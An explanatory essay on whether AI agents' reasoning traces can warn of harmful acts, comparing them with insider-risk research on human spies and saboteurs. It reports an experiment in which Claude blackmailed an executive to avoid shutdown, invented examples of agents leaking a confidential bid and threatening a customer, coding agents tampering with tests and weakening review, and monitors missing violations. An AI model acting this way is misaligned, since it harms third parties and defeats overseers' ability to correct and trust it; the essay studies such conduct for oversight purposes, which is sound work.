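# Reasoning traces as warning signs of harmful action by AI agents

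## Agents, reasoning traces and the argument from insider risk

A language model is a computer program that produces text likely to follow a question or instruction, and developers train it to make that text useful. A language-model agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. Such agents write and run code, search company files and send email. Many also write out reasoning before they act, and this text is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. In some experiments, the trace has included reasoning about whether to blackmail someone, leak information or commit sabotage shortly before the model did so.

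Personnel security specialists, who deal with an organisation's own staff, have long watched for what they call "concerning behaviour". This is conduct, such as a rule violation, that signals raised risk before a hostile act. Some researchers now describe AI agents as a new kind of insider. If the comparison holds, an agent's reasoning trace is an obvious place to look for similar early signs.

### The agent loop

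An agent runs in a loop. The model receives an input, which contains its instructions, a list of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. It writes a reasoning trace and then a tool call, which is a command in a fixed format that ordinary software carries out. The software returns the result as text, which is added to the input, and the model starts again. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call. Some agents write a trace at every turn of the loop, while others do so only at some turns.

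In an invented example, an office manager asks an email agent to get the monthly price of a printer lease below £900 by Friday. The agent can search the mailbox, open messages and send them. In its first trace, the agent notes that it needs the supplier's current offer, and its first tool call is a search for "printer lease". The search returns the supplier's offer of £980 and a rival firm's bid of £850, marked confidential. The next trace reads: "The rival bid is confidential, but the supplier would probably match it if they saw it. I'll attach it to my reply." The agent's next tool call sends the email with the bid attached. On Friday the supplier comes down to £860, and the agent reports the new price in its final answer.

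The leak happened when the model made the tool call. Until then, the model had only produced text, and anyone who read the trace could have stopped the email. Afterwards, the outgoing mail contained an ordinary-looking reply with an attachment, and the final answer was true but didn't mention anything wrong.

### Scratchpads, trained traces and summaries

The term "chain of thought" covers two different kinds of text. The older kind is the prompted scratchpad, in which a user or researcher asks an ordinary language model to reason step by step before it answers, sometimes in a space that the prompt describes as private. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and government institutes, argues that this kind has a weakness, because text that a model writes on request is under the same pressure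 to look helpful and harmless as anything else it writes. A model trained to sound considerate will tend to sound considerate in its scratchpad too.

A reasoning model writes its trace because training has rewarded it for doing so. In the simplest version of this training, developers let the model write at length, score only the final answer or the finished task, and adjust the model so that text leading to high scores becomes more likely. Because developers don't score the reasoning itself, Korbak and colleagues infer that it may contain things that training discourages in answers, including an intent to misbehave.

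They add that the transformer, the design beneath nearly all leading models, can carry out only so many steps of computation in sequence before it has to write something down. A long enough chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. On easier tasks, the model may write out its reasoning but does not have to. Attaching a confidential file to an email takes very little reasoning, so an agent might do it without leaving a warning sign in its trace.

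Users of commercial products often don't see the raw trace, which is the text the model itself wrote, but a tidier summary written by another model. A summary of the printer run might well drop the sentence about the confidential bid, or soften it to a remark about comparing offers. The developer of a commercial model has the raw trace and can run its own checks on it, while a business that rents the model over the internet will usually receive the tool calls, the final answer and at most a summary. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, and whoever runs it can read the full raw trace.

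Even official inspectors depend on the developer's terms. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a report in a Brazilian business magazine, OpenAI temporarily asked the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, to process raw traces only with OpenAI's own models. AISI said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Korbak and colleagues considered showing raw traces to everybody but made no recommendation either way, because publicity could push developers to train traces to look safe for legal and reputational reasons. For now, an employer that wants to watch its agents for warning signs may not have the raw traces in which they would appear.

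### What a monitor sees

A monitor is a person or program that reads an agent's traces, actions or both and flags suspected harm. Agents produce too much text for people to read all of it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from AISI, describes using a language model as the monitor, alongside conventional security and network monitoring, as common practice. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already run such monitors during training, testing and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). A flag can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review (AISI, *Technical primer*, 2026). In the printer example, the software around the agent could block the email, substitute a harmless one or hold it until the manager has looked at it.

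Monitors differ in what they receive, and Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, compare three arrangements:

- A trace-only monitor reads the reasoning without any tool calls, tool results or final answer. In the printer run it would find the plan to attach the bid, but it could not check whether the email went out.
- An actions-only monitor reads the tool calls, their results and the final answer. It would have to connect the attachment with the word "confidential" in an earlier search result.
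- A monitor with access to everything reads the plan and the email together. OpenAI generally uses this arrangement in practice.

In the tests by Guan and colleagues, monitors that read only the trace substantially outperformed those that read only the actions, and monitors that read everything generally did best. But a later result means that organisations cannot assume a monitor will catch more if it has more to read. Exame reports on a simulated security exercise in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, monitored another, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it had only the action log, and 51% when it also had the raw trace. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the difference, so the size of the effect is uncertain. AISI points to the risk that models from one family share blind spots, and a plausible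 explanation in a trace may also lead a monitor to accept an action it should have flagged.

Two terms recur in this research. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer or act. Monitorability is how accurately a given monitor can use the information it receives to predict a stated property of an agent's actions, such as whether they will do harm. A trace can be faithful without being useful to a monitor. Guan and colleagues give the example of a faithful trace in French and a monitor that cannot process French. Conversely, the printer agent's trace might omit most of the model's computation and still reveal the leak. Guan and colleagues therefore hold that oversight needs monitorability but can usually do without proof of faithfulness.

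### The argument in six premises

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper by a personnel-security specialist and an AI researcher, defines a "human insider" as any person who abuses an organisation's trust through conduct that could cause harm. Martin and Mercer write that the definition fits AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memorandum from the testing organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, treats insider risk as having two elements, authorised access and actions that can cause damage, whether intended or not. An agent that has full access to a mailbox as part of its job and leaks a bid meets both criteria.

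The best-known experiment comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, recounts how Anthropic's researchers gave Claude control of a fictional company's email account in 2025. The messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and meant to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude wrote to him and threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Most of the 16 models tested in similar set-ups, which came from several developers, showed some propensity to blackmail.

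The researchers designed these scenarios to produce a conflict, and Pistillo and colleagues caution that an agent that misbehaves in such tests will not necessarily misbehave in deployment. Anthropic has since reported a blackmail rate near zero for a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The experiments therefore show that agents can act as a hostile insider would, but not how often they do. They are no longer the only evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) refers to recent incidents in which agents did not behave as intended, one of them during AISI's own testing.

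Personnel security favours early action. Martin and Mercer's first principle is that an organisation does better to detect warning signs than to catch the perpetrator after the damage. Shaw and Sellers's critical-path model of how insider risk builds up includes concerning behaviours as a distinct step before the hostile act. But neither Martin and Mercer nor Pistillo and colleagues identify reasoning traces as the AI counterpart of those behaviours. Martin and Mercer also warn against taking a trace as a literal record of how a model reached its conclusion, though they add that people's explanations of their own decisions are not reliable records either.

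To get from the insider comparison to the trace as a warning sign, one needs six premises:

1. Reasoning traces play the role for AI agents that concerning behaviours play for human insiders.
2. Traces carry information about the harmful act.
3. That information appears before the act.
4. Traces separate dangerous runs from harmless ones, a run being one passage of an agent through a task.
5. The warning, where there is one, arrives in time for someone to stop the act.
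6. These properties survive the training of new models.

If all six premises hold, an organisation can treat a troubling reasoning trace as grounds to investigate or intervene, much as its security staff treat a troubling pattern of conduct. Any one premise can fail while the others hold, and the consequences depend on which one fails.

A monitor could still catch the leak even if the comparison with concerning behaviours is wrong and the sentence about the rival bid is more like an overheard plan than an earlier breach of the rules. The argument would lose only the support it draws from experience with human insiders, which is modest. Martin and Mercer concede that practitioners still struggle to find valid and reliable predictors of insider risk in people. They had already judged the task harder for AI in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, an earlier commentary for RUSI,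 a London defence institute. Graves compares the visible trace less favourably, to the polygraph and the interview, which a subject can learn to manage; Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed his polygraphs.

The claim about information fails when a trace doesn't mention the harmful act. Guan and colleagues print two traces from a coding task that had no honest solution. The model tampered with the tests in both runs. In one trace it describes a trick and calls it "arguably cheating", while the other trace contains no hint of wrongdoing. Traces that omit the act might still differ from those of safe runs in some other way, such as an odd style, but that difference wouldn't show a monitor which tool call to stop.

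A reasoning trace can warn of a harmful action only if it comes before the action. The printer agent might send the bid first and mention the leak only in its next trace. An investigator would learn a good deal from that trace and could tell the run from a harmless one, but it would come too late to warn anyone. Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions will need no written reasoning beforehand.

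A monitor can raise false alarms even when reasoning traces are informative. A well-behaved agent might write, "The rival bid is confidential, so I must not use it," and a monitor that flagged every mention of confidential material would flag that run too. With enough such runs, the staff who review the flags would spend most of their time on agents that had done nothing wrong.

Whether the warning arrives in time depends on the organisation as much as on the model. In the printer run, the incriminating sentence comes just before the tool call. Software that holds each email until a monitor has read the trace could stop the leak, but a security officer who reviews the week's logs on Monday could only report it after the fact.

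Finally, all of this might hold for current agents but not for the next generation. The evidence on training is mixed. Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that produces reasoning models, did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale of the leading models they studied. OpenAI's later *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces. It uses two indirect measures, which it calls imperfect: how capable models are without a written trace, and how far they can control what a trace contains. Taylor and colleagues, who tracked the properties that monitorability depends on in AISI's tests of models before release, report that many of them are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. A firm that has checked its monitor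 against one model would have to check it again for the next.

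## Concerning behaviours in the study of human insiders

After an employee turns out to be a spy or a saboteur, investigators often find that colleagues had noticed something wrong. In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), Shaw and Sellers examined whether these missed warnings follow a pattern, using case files and earlier studies of espionage, leaks, computer sabotage and workplace killings. They described the pattern with the critical-path model, named after a technique that businesses and medical organisations use to find the weakest points in a process.

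### The four elements of the model

The path starts with personal predispositions, the vulnerabilities people bring to a job. Shaw and Sellers list psychiatric or medical conditions that impair judgement, difficulty getting along with others, earlier rule-breaking, and ties to people with criminal or competing interests. In one study they cite, 20 of 24 convicted American spies had difficulties with alcohol. Few people with such histories ever harm their employer, and according to the model, those who do act only after further strain.

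That strain comes from stressors, which may be personal, professional or financial. Even a welcome change such as a promotion can be a stressor, since it demands adjustment. Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army, did most of his spying during the three years when his wife was dying of cancer.

Concerning behaviours come next in Shaw and Sellers's account, and are those that managers or coworkers have seen for themselves. They include quarrels with colleagues, security violations, financial misconduct and unreported foreign travel. They overlap with predispositions and differ from them only in timing. An arrest for drink-driving is a predisposition if it happens before someone joins an organisation, but a concerning behaviour if it happens a year into the job.

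The last element is a problematic response by the organisation. Managers may ignore the behaviour, investigate it badly or overreact. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose company dismissed him for spying on its executives' messages. Several years later he hacked the company, and he said afterwards that he did it because security staff had treated him in a rude and humiliating way.

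According to Shaw and Sellers, risk grows as these factors accumulate, and the factors tend to appear in roughly the order given here. Very few employees show all of them, and good management can take a person off the path at any stage. The claim about order has the weakest support, because it rests on an unpublished analysis from 2010, and later in the article Shaw and Sellers list the order as a hypothesis that researchers could still test.

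### One case on the path

Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, passed a huge amount of classified material to WikiLeaks in 2010. In Shaw and Sellers' account of her path, her predispositions included long-standing psychological difficulties, an incident in which she pulled a knife on her stepmother, and years of contact with hackers. The stressors they identify include her parents' divorce, alcoholism in the family, bullying, lost jobs and trouble in the Army.

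Her concerning behaviours began early. During basic training, instructors recommended that she be discharged. She was later reprimanded for posting a YouTube video showing the inside of a secure facility for classified information. She reacted violently to a counselling session about her performance. The Army referred her for psychiatric treatment, demoted her and planned to discharge her.

According to Shaw and Sellers, the Army responded poorly at each step. It ignored the recommendation to discharge her and psychological advice not to deploy her. After the violent episode and the demotion, it took away her weapon but not her access to classified systems. Her superiors had seen that something was wrong, but they appear to have prepared for violence, and she did the harm through a computer instead.

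The case also shows that the categories fit loosely. Several entries under concerning behaviours, such as the demotion and the planned discharge, are things the Army did to Manning. They show that her superiors were worried, but a demotion is also a professional stressor, and an analyst could reasonably file it under either heading. The YouTube video, by contrast, was her own conduct, was visible to other people, and involved the careless handling of secrets. Shaw and Sellers use it to illustrate their point that a concerning behaviour sometimes indicates what form the later attack will take.

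### Preparation and disclosure

Manning also offered her material to two news organisations before the leak, and members of the hacking community knew of her plans. Shaw and Sellers discuss such facts under the commission of the hostile act, separately from concerning behaviours.

Preparation is work towards the act, such as research, rehearsal, buying equipment or trying to gain access. Aaron Alexis, who attacked colleagues at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013, bought a shotgun and a hacksaw to shorten its barrel, and spent hours practising at a range. Disclosure means telling someone else about the intention or plan. Specialists in violence prevention call this leakage, and their assessment tools separate it from preparation. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*, which examines a checklist called the TRAP-18, codes research, planning and preparation as "pathway" behaviour, and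 telling a third party of an intent to harm a target as leakage.

*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), a joint US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University study of computer sabotage, describes a case with all of these signals. A technician told his employer by email that he would fix modems "with very little effort and no attention to detail". He wrote to a coworker that he might end up pummelling the company's owner. He then resigned, and the owner let him keep his email account as a paying customer. Several weeks later, he used bogus accounts he had created to change the administrators' passwords and delete the billing system and two internal databases. Before the sabotage, he had told a relative and a former coworker by email that he meant to harm the company.

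The email about the modems was concerning behaviour. It showed that the employee was resentful but contained nothing about databases. The remark about the owner mentioned a different kind of harm from the sabotage. Only the bogus accounts and the later emails related directly to the sabotage. The bogus accounts were preparation, and anyone who found them would have known where to intervene. The later emails, to the relative and the former coworker, were disclosure, but as far as the account shows, neither recipient passed them on.

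A concerning behaviour may appear long before the person has decided to do anything, so it can alert an observer early to a troubled employee but reveals little about any particular act. Preparation and disclosure presuppose an intention, so they reveal much more, though usually later and to fewer people. In a later overview of the model, Shaw adds "crime scripts", the steps insiders take to carry out an attack, to the model's factors.

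### Where the percentages come from

Shaw and Sellers support the model with three figures. They write that in a study of offences involving computer systems, 80% of the offenders had already come to their organisation's attention through concerning behaviour. In attacks on the financial sector, planning was noticeable in 37% of cases, and in 31% other people had specific information about the insider's plans, intentions or activities.

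The last two figures appear, with identical breakdowns, in the sabotage study by Keeney and colleagues, which covers 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in industries from telecommunications to food. They do not describe the financial sector. The 80% figure also appears in that study, with nearly the same examples. *Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report from the same project, is the financial-sector study. It examined 23 incidents, mostly frauds, carried out by 26 people, and its results look quite different.

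| | Sabotage (Keeney and colleagues) | Banking and finance (Randazzo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Insider had drawn concern beforehand | 80% | 27% |
| Insider planned the act in advance | 62% | 81% |
| Planning was noticeable | 37% | 31% |
| Someone else knew of plans, intentions or activities | 31% | 85% |

Motive probably explains much of the gap in the first row. Revenge was a motive in 84% of the sabotage cases, and other people saw 57% of the saboteurs as disgruntled. In the banking cases, 81% of the insiders wanted money, and managers or coworkers considered only 15% of the insiders difficult to manage. One was a well-paid, well-respected salesman who committed credit card fraud after ten years of outstanding service. Concerning behaviour seems fairly common among angry insiders and much less common among those who want money.

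The 27% is seven people out of 26, but the researchers had no information on eight of the others. Among the 18 they had information on, the share is 39%, which is still about half the share among the saboteurs. The two samples also overlap a little, since Keeney and colleagues probably included the four sabotage cases from the banking study.

The 85% in the last row is weak evidence that bank insiders talk freely, because most of the people who knew were accomplices or stood to benefit (74%). Coworkers knew in only 22% of incidents, and accomplices have good reason to keep quiet. In the sabotage cases fewer people knew, but those who did were usually coworkers, who might have reported it.

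The figure given for the fourth element of the model is also doubtful. Shaw and Sellers write that dismissed employees committed more than 80% of the incidents of sabotage against critical infrastructure systems. Keeney and colleagues studied the same kind of sabotage and found that 59% of the insiders were former employees or contractors, and that just under half of these had been fired. Dismissal was the most common trigger in their data, but it made up only 47% of the triggering events they list.

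### Offenders who came to light

Even the correct figures give only the share of known saboteurs who had shown concerning behaviour. A security manager wants to know the reverse, the chance that an employee who shows such behaviour will turn to sabotage. Neither study includes a comparison group of employees who did no harm. Many people are sometimes late for work or argue with colleagues, and without knowing how many, one cannot say whether 80% is higher than the rate among other employees.

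Both teams also found their incidents through press reports, court databases and Secret Service investigations, and both warn that the results may not hold for incidents that organisations did not disclose. Of the saboteurs, 90% faced criminal charges. The data therefore leave out insiders who caused harm without showing concerning behaviour and were never identified. The researchers also worked backwards from the damage to the moment when the insider first had the idea, so they knew in every case what they were looking for.

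Research on mass shootings shows how much this kind of selection can matter. Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi (2026), in *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings*, report that 85.7% of perpetrators communicated violent thoughts or intentions before the attack. They had identified 370 mass public shootings in the United States between 1999 and 2024, but analysed only the 171 in which they found warning behaviours or communications. *Cumulative and co-occurring strains among mass public shooting perpetrators*, a paper on the same cases, also states that the sample was limited to shootings with confirmed evidence of either.

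The 85.7% is therefore a share of perpetrators already known to have given some warning, and amounts to about 150 people. Confirmed leakage occurred in roughly 40% of all 370 shootings. The true share can't be calculated from the 85.7%, but it could be higher than 40% because some perpetrators in the excluded cases may have told someone who never came forward.

Selecting only completed attacks can also hide warnings that worked. If a plotter tells a friend and the friend calls the police, the attack never happens and is left out of the study. *An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings* compares 149 averted plots with 80 completed attacks and finds leakage significantly more often in the averted ones. The paper gives the percentages as 82.4 and 17.6. Since these add up to 100, they appear to show how the cases with leakage were split between the two groups. The reported test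 statistic exactly fits that reading, with leakage in 89 averted plots and 19 completed attacks. On those counts, leakage occurred in about 60% of averted plots and 24% of completed attacks.

The 60% figure is not necessarily the better estimate for plotters in general, because records of averted plots are also incomplete. They omit plots that nobody heard about and that the plotter abandoned. Still, the comparison suggests that studies of people who carried out an attack may understate how often would-be attackers give themselves away. Studies of insiders could have the same gap. If a manager noticed an employee's quarrels, offered help and so prevented a leak, that employee would not appear in any file of insider offences.

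### How much of the path other people can see

Violence researchers have also asked directly whether warning signs are visible. They use Calhoun and Weston's pathway to intended violence, a model that starts with a grievance and moves through violent ideas, research and planning, preparation, and testing security at the target to the attack itself. People can skip stages, repeat them or go through several at once. Unlike the critical-path model, it focuses on movement towards one act of violence. Its middle stages correspond to what Shaw and Sellers call preparation.

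Jones and colleagues tested this model in a 2024 quantitative study in the *Journal of Threat Assessment and Management*, examining whether all pathway behaviours are observable. Campus Safety Magazine's *Part 3* (2025), by two members of the FBI's Behavioral Analysis Unit and a retired colleague, gives the study's main result. For active shooters, all the steps of the pathway were intact and observable 58% of the time. Karie Gibson worked on both the study and the article. The article does not give the number of shooters or explain how the researchers decided that a step was observable, so the figure is hard to compare with others.

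In the remaining 42% of cases, at least one step was absent or could not be observed, but an observer may still have seen several of the others. Steps were judged "observable" after the attack, with the whole history available, so no one person necessarily saw every step at the time or understood what the steps meant.

The same article compares active shooters with "persons of concern", people who had worried those around them but were not active shooters. Teachers and other authority figures noticed the shooters' behaviour much later on the pathway, and much less often, than that of persons of concern. The FBI authors suggest that shooters are better at evading detection, and describe some who exploited the affection of parents, friends and teachers to deflect questions. If that is right, the people who cause the most alarm and the people who attack are partly different groups.

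### What the model's developers concede

In 2022 Shaw and a co-author published a review of the critical-path model's strengths and weaknesses, which includes most of the objections above in some form. The two psychologists acknowledge that nobody has yet fully validated the model against agreed criteria. The model is based entirely on people who were investigated and caught, and usually prosecuted. Shaw and his co-author compare this to a familiar bias in medicine, where researchers who study only hospital patients can find links between conditions that do not hold in the wider population.

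They also accept that the model works by looking for people who stand out, so it may detect almost nothing about an insider who moves quietly towards an attack. Their example is Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba. Yet Shaw and Sellers had used Montes to illustrate concerning behaviour, citing the way she alienated colleagues and reportedly walked out of an urgent Pentagon meeting during a crisis. Both descriptions may be accurate, because someone who already knew she was a spy could recognise the signs, while her colleagues at the time presumably saw the habits of a difficult analyst.

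The developers also acknowledge that harmful insiders are so rare that even an excellent instrument will produce false alarms, and that these can damage an employee who meant no harm. They recommend using the model only alongside other evidence.

Against these concessions they set a pilot study. Assessors scored three groups of people on the factors in the model. Those the developers call "known good" averaged 14.8, people referred for investigation averaged 27.0, and "known bad" offenders from the archives averaged 51.7. The scores rise in the expected order, which is at least consistent with the model. As evidence that it can predict an offence, they are weak, for several reasons:

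- The offenders had already offended. Assessors who score an archived case may know how it ended, and the developers do not say that anyone concealed this from them.
- The score is for the most part a simple sum of the factors found. A criminal investigation turns up divorces, debts and old quarrels that nobody looks for in an employee in good standing, so a thicker file can produce a higher score by itself.
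- The developers built the model from past offenders. Testing it on archived offenders shows that it describes such people, and the question is whether it would pick out the next one.
- Averages say nothing about overlap. Without the spread of scores and the size of each group, one cannot tell how many innocent employees scored above 27, or how many offenders scored below it.

In a second pilot, the developers scored individuals repeatedly and found that their totals rose as the act approached. The pilot doesn't show how well rising scores predict an act, because it covered only people who were on the way to one. Other employees' scores may also rise during a bad year and then fall again. The developers call the results preliminary and say the model needs studies that follow people over time and comparisons with employees whom investigators suspected and then cleared.

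Practitioners already use the model. Shaw reports that over 2,000 of them have trained in it, and he describes software that scores a new case in about two hours and a shorter index that takes 20 minutes. Another program searches employees' written communications for levels of anger, blame and a sense of victimhood that differ from their peers'. Shaw calls the model a useful heuristic and says that he and his colleagues never meant it to be definitive.

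### What a good precursor has to do

A precursor is an observable event that comes before a harmful act and makes the act more probable in the observer's eyes. The second half of the definition sets a condition that can be written as a ratio, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of future offenders who show the sign ÷ share of everyone else who shows it

A sign is informative only if the ratio is above one, and a higher ratio makes it more informative. Keeney and colleagues found that 80% of saboteurs had drawn concern, but none of the studies in this group reports the share among comparable employees who did not commit sabotage. If that share were, hypothetically, 40%, the ratio would be two, and a manager would learn little from the sign. If it were 5%, the ratio would be 16. How much even a high ratio raises the probability of harm depends on how rare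 the harm is.

A precursor should also indicate what is about to happen. Manning's superiors removed her weapon, and the technician's coworker read about a possible beating. In the shootings that Schildkraut and colleagues analysed, 55.4% of perpetrators had referred to violence or death, but only 40.0% had mentioned anything specific to a mass shooting. Vague signs may justify a conversation with a troubled employee, but they rarely show which door to lock or which account to close. Preparation and disclosure are better guides to what is about to happen.

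A warning sign is more useful if the person being observed cannot easily suppress or reschedule it. One bank insider interviewed by Randazzo and colleagues knew that audits clustered at the end of each month, quarter and year, and committed his offences in between. People may find it harder to control signs they give off without thinking, such as growing irritability, than to work around a check with a known date, though the evidence on school shooters suggests that some people control even these signs.

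Finally, the sign has to reach someone who is able and willing to act on it. Shaw and Sellers name privacy rules, poor communication between offices and coworkers' fear of retaliation among the obstacles. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the FBI's behavioural analysts often find after an attack that several people had each noticed something but no one had combined what they knew. Gathering the information doesn't help, though, if the person who receives it has reasons to ignore it. In one of the banking cases, auditors raised concerns about a currency trader who was hiding illegal trades. The supervisor responsible for both the auditors and the trader told them to drop the matter in case the trader became frustrated and quit.

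## Which part of the critical path a trace corresponds to

An agent's reasoning trace can be more explicit than most of the warnings in the insider case files. In an invented example, a freight company uses an agent to answer customers' email and instructs it to keep a delivery contract with a chain of furniture shops. The agent finds a message from Hale, the chain's transport manager, who plans to cancel on Friday. It also finds an old email in which Hale asked for a receipt for a delivery that never took place. It then writes:

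"Hale cancels on Friday. He asked us for a false receipt in March, and his employer doesn't know. I could offer to keep quiet if he renews. That would be blackmail. A discount might work, but there's no time to get one approved. I'll email Hale about the receipt."

A few seconds later, the agent sends the threat. According to the argument's first premise, this trace is the equivalent of concerning behaviour in an employee. But it could also correspond to other parts of the critical path described in research on human insiders, and the choice affects which lessons from human cases apply.

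### Four readings of one trace

Personnel security already searches text for concerning behaviour. Shaw and Sellers count troublesome communications between coworkers as concerning behaviour, and Shaw's *Implications of the critical pathway to insider risk for current personnel security* describes software that searches employees' writing for signs of disgruntlement. A predisposition that appears during employment also counts as concerning behaviour, so if a model has a tendency towards blackmail, a trace like the one about Hale would be a sign of it.

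But concerning behaviour is mostly conduct that breaks a rule or strains relations with colleagues, and the agent had done neither when it wrote the trace. A clerk who considers blackmailing a customer and says nothing hasn't broken a rule either. The agent also wrote an unusually specific trace, naming the victim, the threat and the demand.

Agents' actions include conduct that fits the category better. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* analyzed 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for cases in which the agent weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. Severe cases occurred in 1.9% of the sessions from one public dataset. A programmer who did the same would have committed an ordinary security violation.

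The trace could instead be preparation. Shaw and Sellers' examples of preparation include research and rehearsal, and in the trace the agent picks out the false receipt, compares blackmail with a discount and settles on a method. A model uses written text as working memory, so these steps may be part of how it arrives at the act. But an agent prepares for something it already intends to do, and the trace shows no intention until its last sentence. If it stopped at "That would be blackmail", it could just as well come from an agent about to drop the idea. Searching the mailbox for more of Hale's receipts would be preparation in the usual sense, but a monitor can see that tool call without the trace.

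In content, the trace most resembles disclosure. Like the technician who told a relative by email that he meant to harm his company, the agent states its plan, and a reader would know which message to stop. But the agent isn't telling anyone. The company can read the trace only because its software keeps a copy, which makes the text more like a diary or an intercepted note. The advantage is that the trace goes to whoever holds the logs, whereas people choose whom they tell, often someone who won't report it. Because the agent isn't telling anyone, figures on how often human offenders reveal their plans are no guide to how often agents write theirs down.

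Finally, the trace might be the counterpart of private thought, which personnel security cannot observe. Nobody knows how many honest employees have thought of blackmail and dropped the idea. A company that treated every trace containing such a thought as a plot would hold its agents to a standard it has never applied to its staff. However, a trace is not private if the company stores it, and researchers disagree about whether it counts as thought.

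None of the four readings fits completely, and concerning behaviour, which the premise depends on, is among the weaker ones. The trace has the content of a disclosed plan and may partly serve as preparation, but the company obtains it in the way it would obtain an intercepted note. The premise therefore fails as a claim about the critical path. A trace may still be a precursor, but the evidence for that has to come from agents. For the freight company, the trace's final sentence would justify holding the email, while the remark about the receipt would justify only a closer look.

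### Three senses of "precede"

Calling a trace a precursor to a harmful act can mean that it is written before the act, that it predicts the act, or that it helps to cause the act.

An agent that writes a trace normally does so before its tool call, but this order is little evidence that the reasoning in the trace led to the call. In some of the sessions covered by *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them.

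A trace predicts an act if the act is more common after such text than without it. Suppose the freight company's agent handles 1,000 similar cases and commits blackmail in 50 of them. Its traces mention damaging information about the customer in 45 of those 50 cases and in 95 of the other 950. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 10%, or nine. By this test, even a trace in which the agent rejects the act can be a warning. If agents on routine tasks never bring up disabling tests, an agent that writes "I shouldn't disable the tests" may deserve attention.

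A trace helps to cause an act if the agent would have acted differently with different text. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this with the scenario in which a model can blackmail an executive. They collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models. At each sentence, they had the model write the rest of the trace again, 100 times. Models often returned to an idea after the researchers had removed it, so the researchers kept removing it until it stayed away. They then compared the outcomes, which ranged from explicit blackmail to acceptance:

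effect of a sentence = D(outcomes without its content ‖ outcomes with it)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero when the two are identical. Statements about self-preservation, such as a declaration that the model's survival comes before ethics, had an effect of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. In the freight company's case, this suggests that the idea of offering Hale silence in return for a renewal would matter more than any remark about the agent's own interests.

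A sentence with no causal effect can still be a useful warning. The technician's rude email about modems showed that he was resentful, even though it didn't delete any databases. Similarly, a monitor can use talk of self-preservation as a warning if it is more common in harmful runs than in harmless ones. Macar and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether it is, because all the traces they started from ended in blackmail.

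Causation matters more to anyone who hopes to prevent harm by editing the trace. Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, for example by raising doubts or ethical concerns. In about 65% of cases, the plan changed in the text right around the insertion, but the final blackmail rate changed little. Discouraging sentences that the model had generated at that point worked much better and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The freight company would therefore do better to block the email than to rely on adding "This is wrong" to the trace.

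### How agents differ from employees

The most obvious difference is speed. Thomas Dolce did most of his spying over about three years, while the freight company's agent went from finding the receipt to sending the threat in seconds. That leaves observers no time to talk to the agent, look into its difficulties or give it other work. Warning signs also have no time to build up, and that build-up is central to the critical-path model. One small advantage is that the agent's instructions, the message about Friday, the trace and the threat are all in one log, whereas investigators of human insiders usually have to piece the story together from several people's memories.

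A company may also run many copies of one model. A bad trace in one conversation is then evidence about all the others, and there are enough runs to count how often such traces occur. But running many copies also makes the damage harder to limit. At the 1.9% rate found in the coding sessions, a firm with 1,000 sessions a day would have about 19 severe cases daily. Unlike dismissing a spy, ending one run leaves every other copy at work, so the firm would have to change the model, its instructions or its access.

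The observer gains most from being able to repeat a run. Chelsea Manning's deployment to Iraq can't be repeated to see how often she would leak, but the freight company can restore the agent's input from the moment the agent found the receipt, run it 100 times with the email disconnected, and count both the threats and the traces that came before them. If the company does the same with ordinary cases, it can estimate both probabilities in the likelihood ratio, which the insider studies could not provide. Martin and Mercer similarly describe language models as well suited to testing, because they are endlessly patient and many automated tests can run quickly.

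Repetition also shows that a single trace can prove little. Macar and colleagues stress that each trace is one sample from the many that a model could have written. Whether a trace is alarming or clean, it may not reflect how often the model does harm.

Another difference is that training produces an AI's traces. Martin and Mercer point out that an AI insider's training data may have included every known insider case, which could help it avoid detection. The same data make its traces harder to interpret. A model may write like a blackmailer only because it has learned from stories about blackmailers, so an observer can't tell from the wording alone whether a threat is likely to follow.

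Agents also have no employment history, so an observer can't see the start of the critical path. In an early study cited by Shaw and Sellers, 30% of insiders who attacked critical computer systems had significant earlier violations, including arrests. Martin and Mercer review the usual checks on job applicants, such as identity, criminal record and work history, and conclude that none applies directly to an AI. They suggest instead using developers' documents on a model's purpose and test results, and perhaps a record of wrongdoing kept by a body such as AISI.

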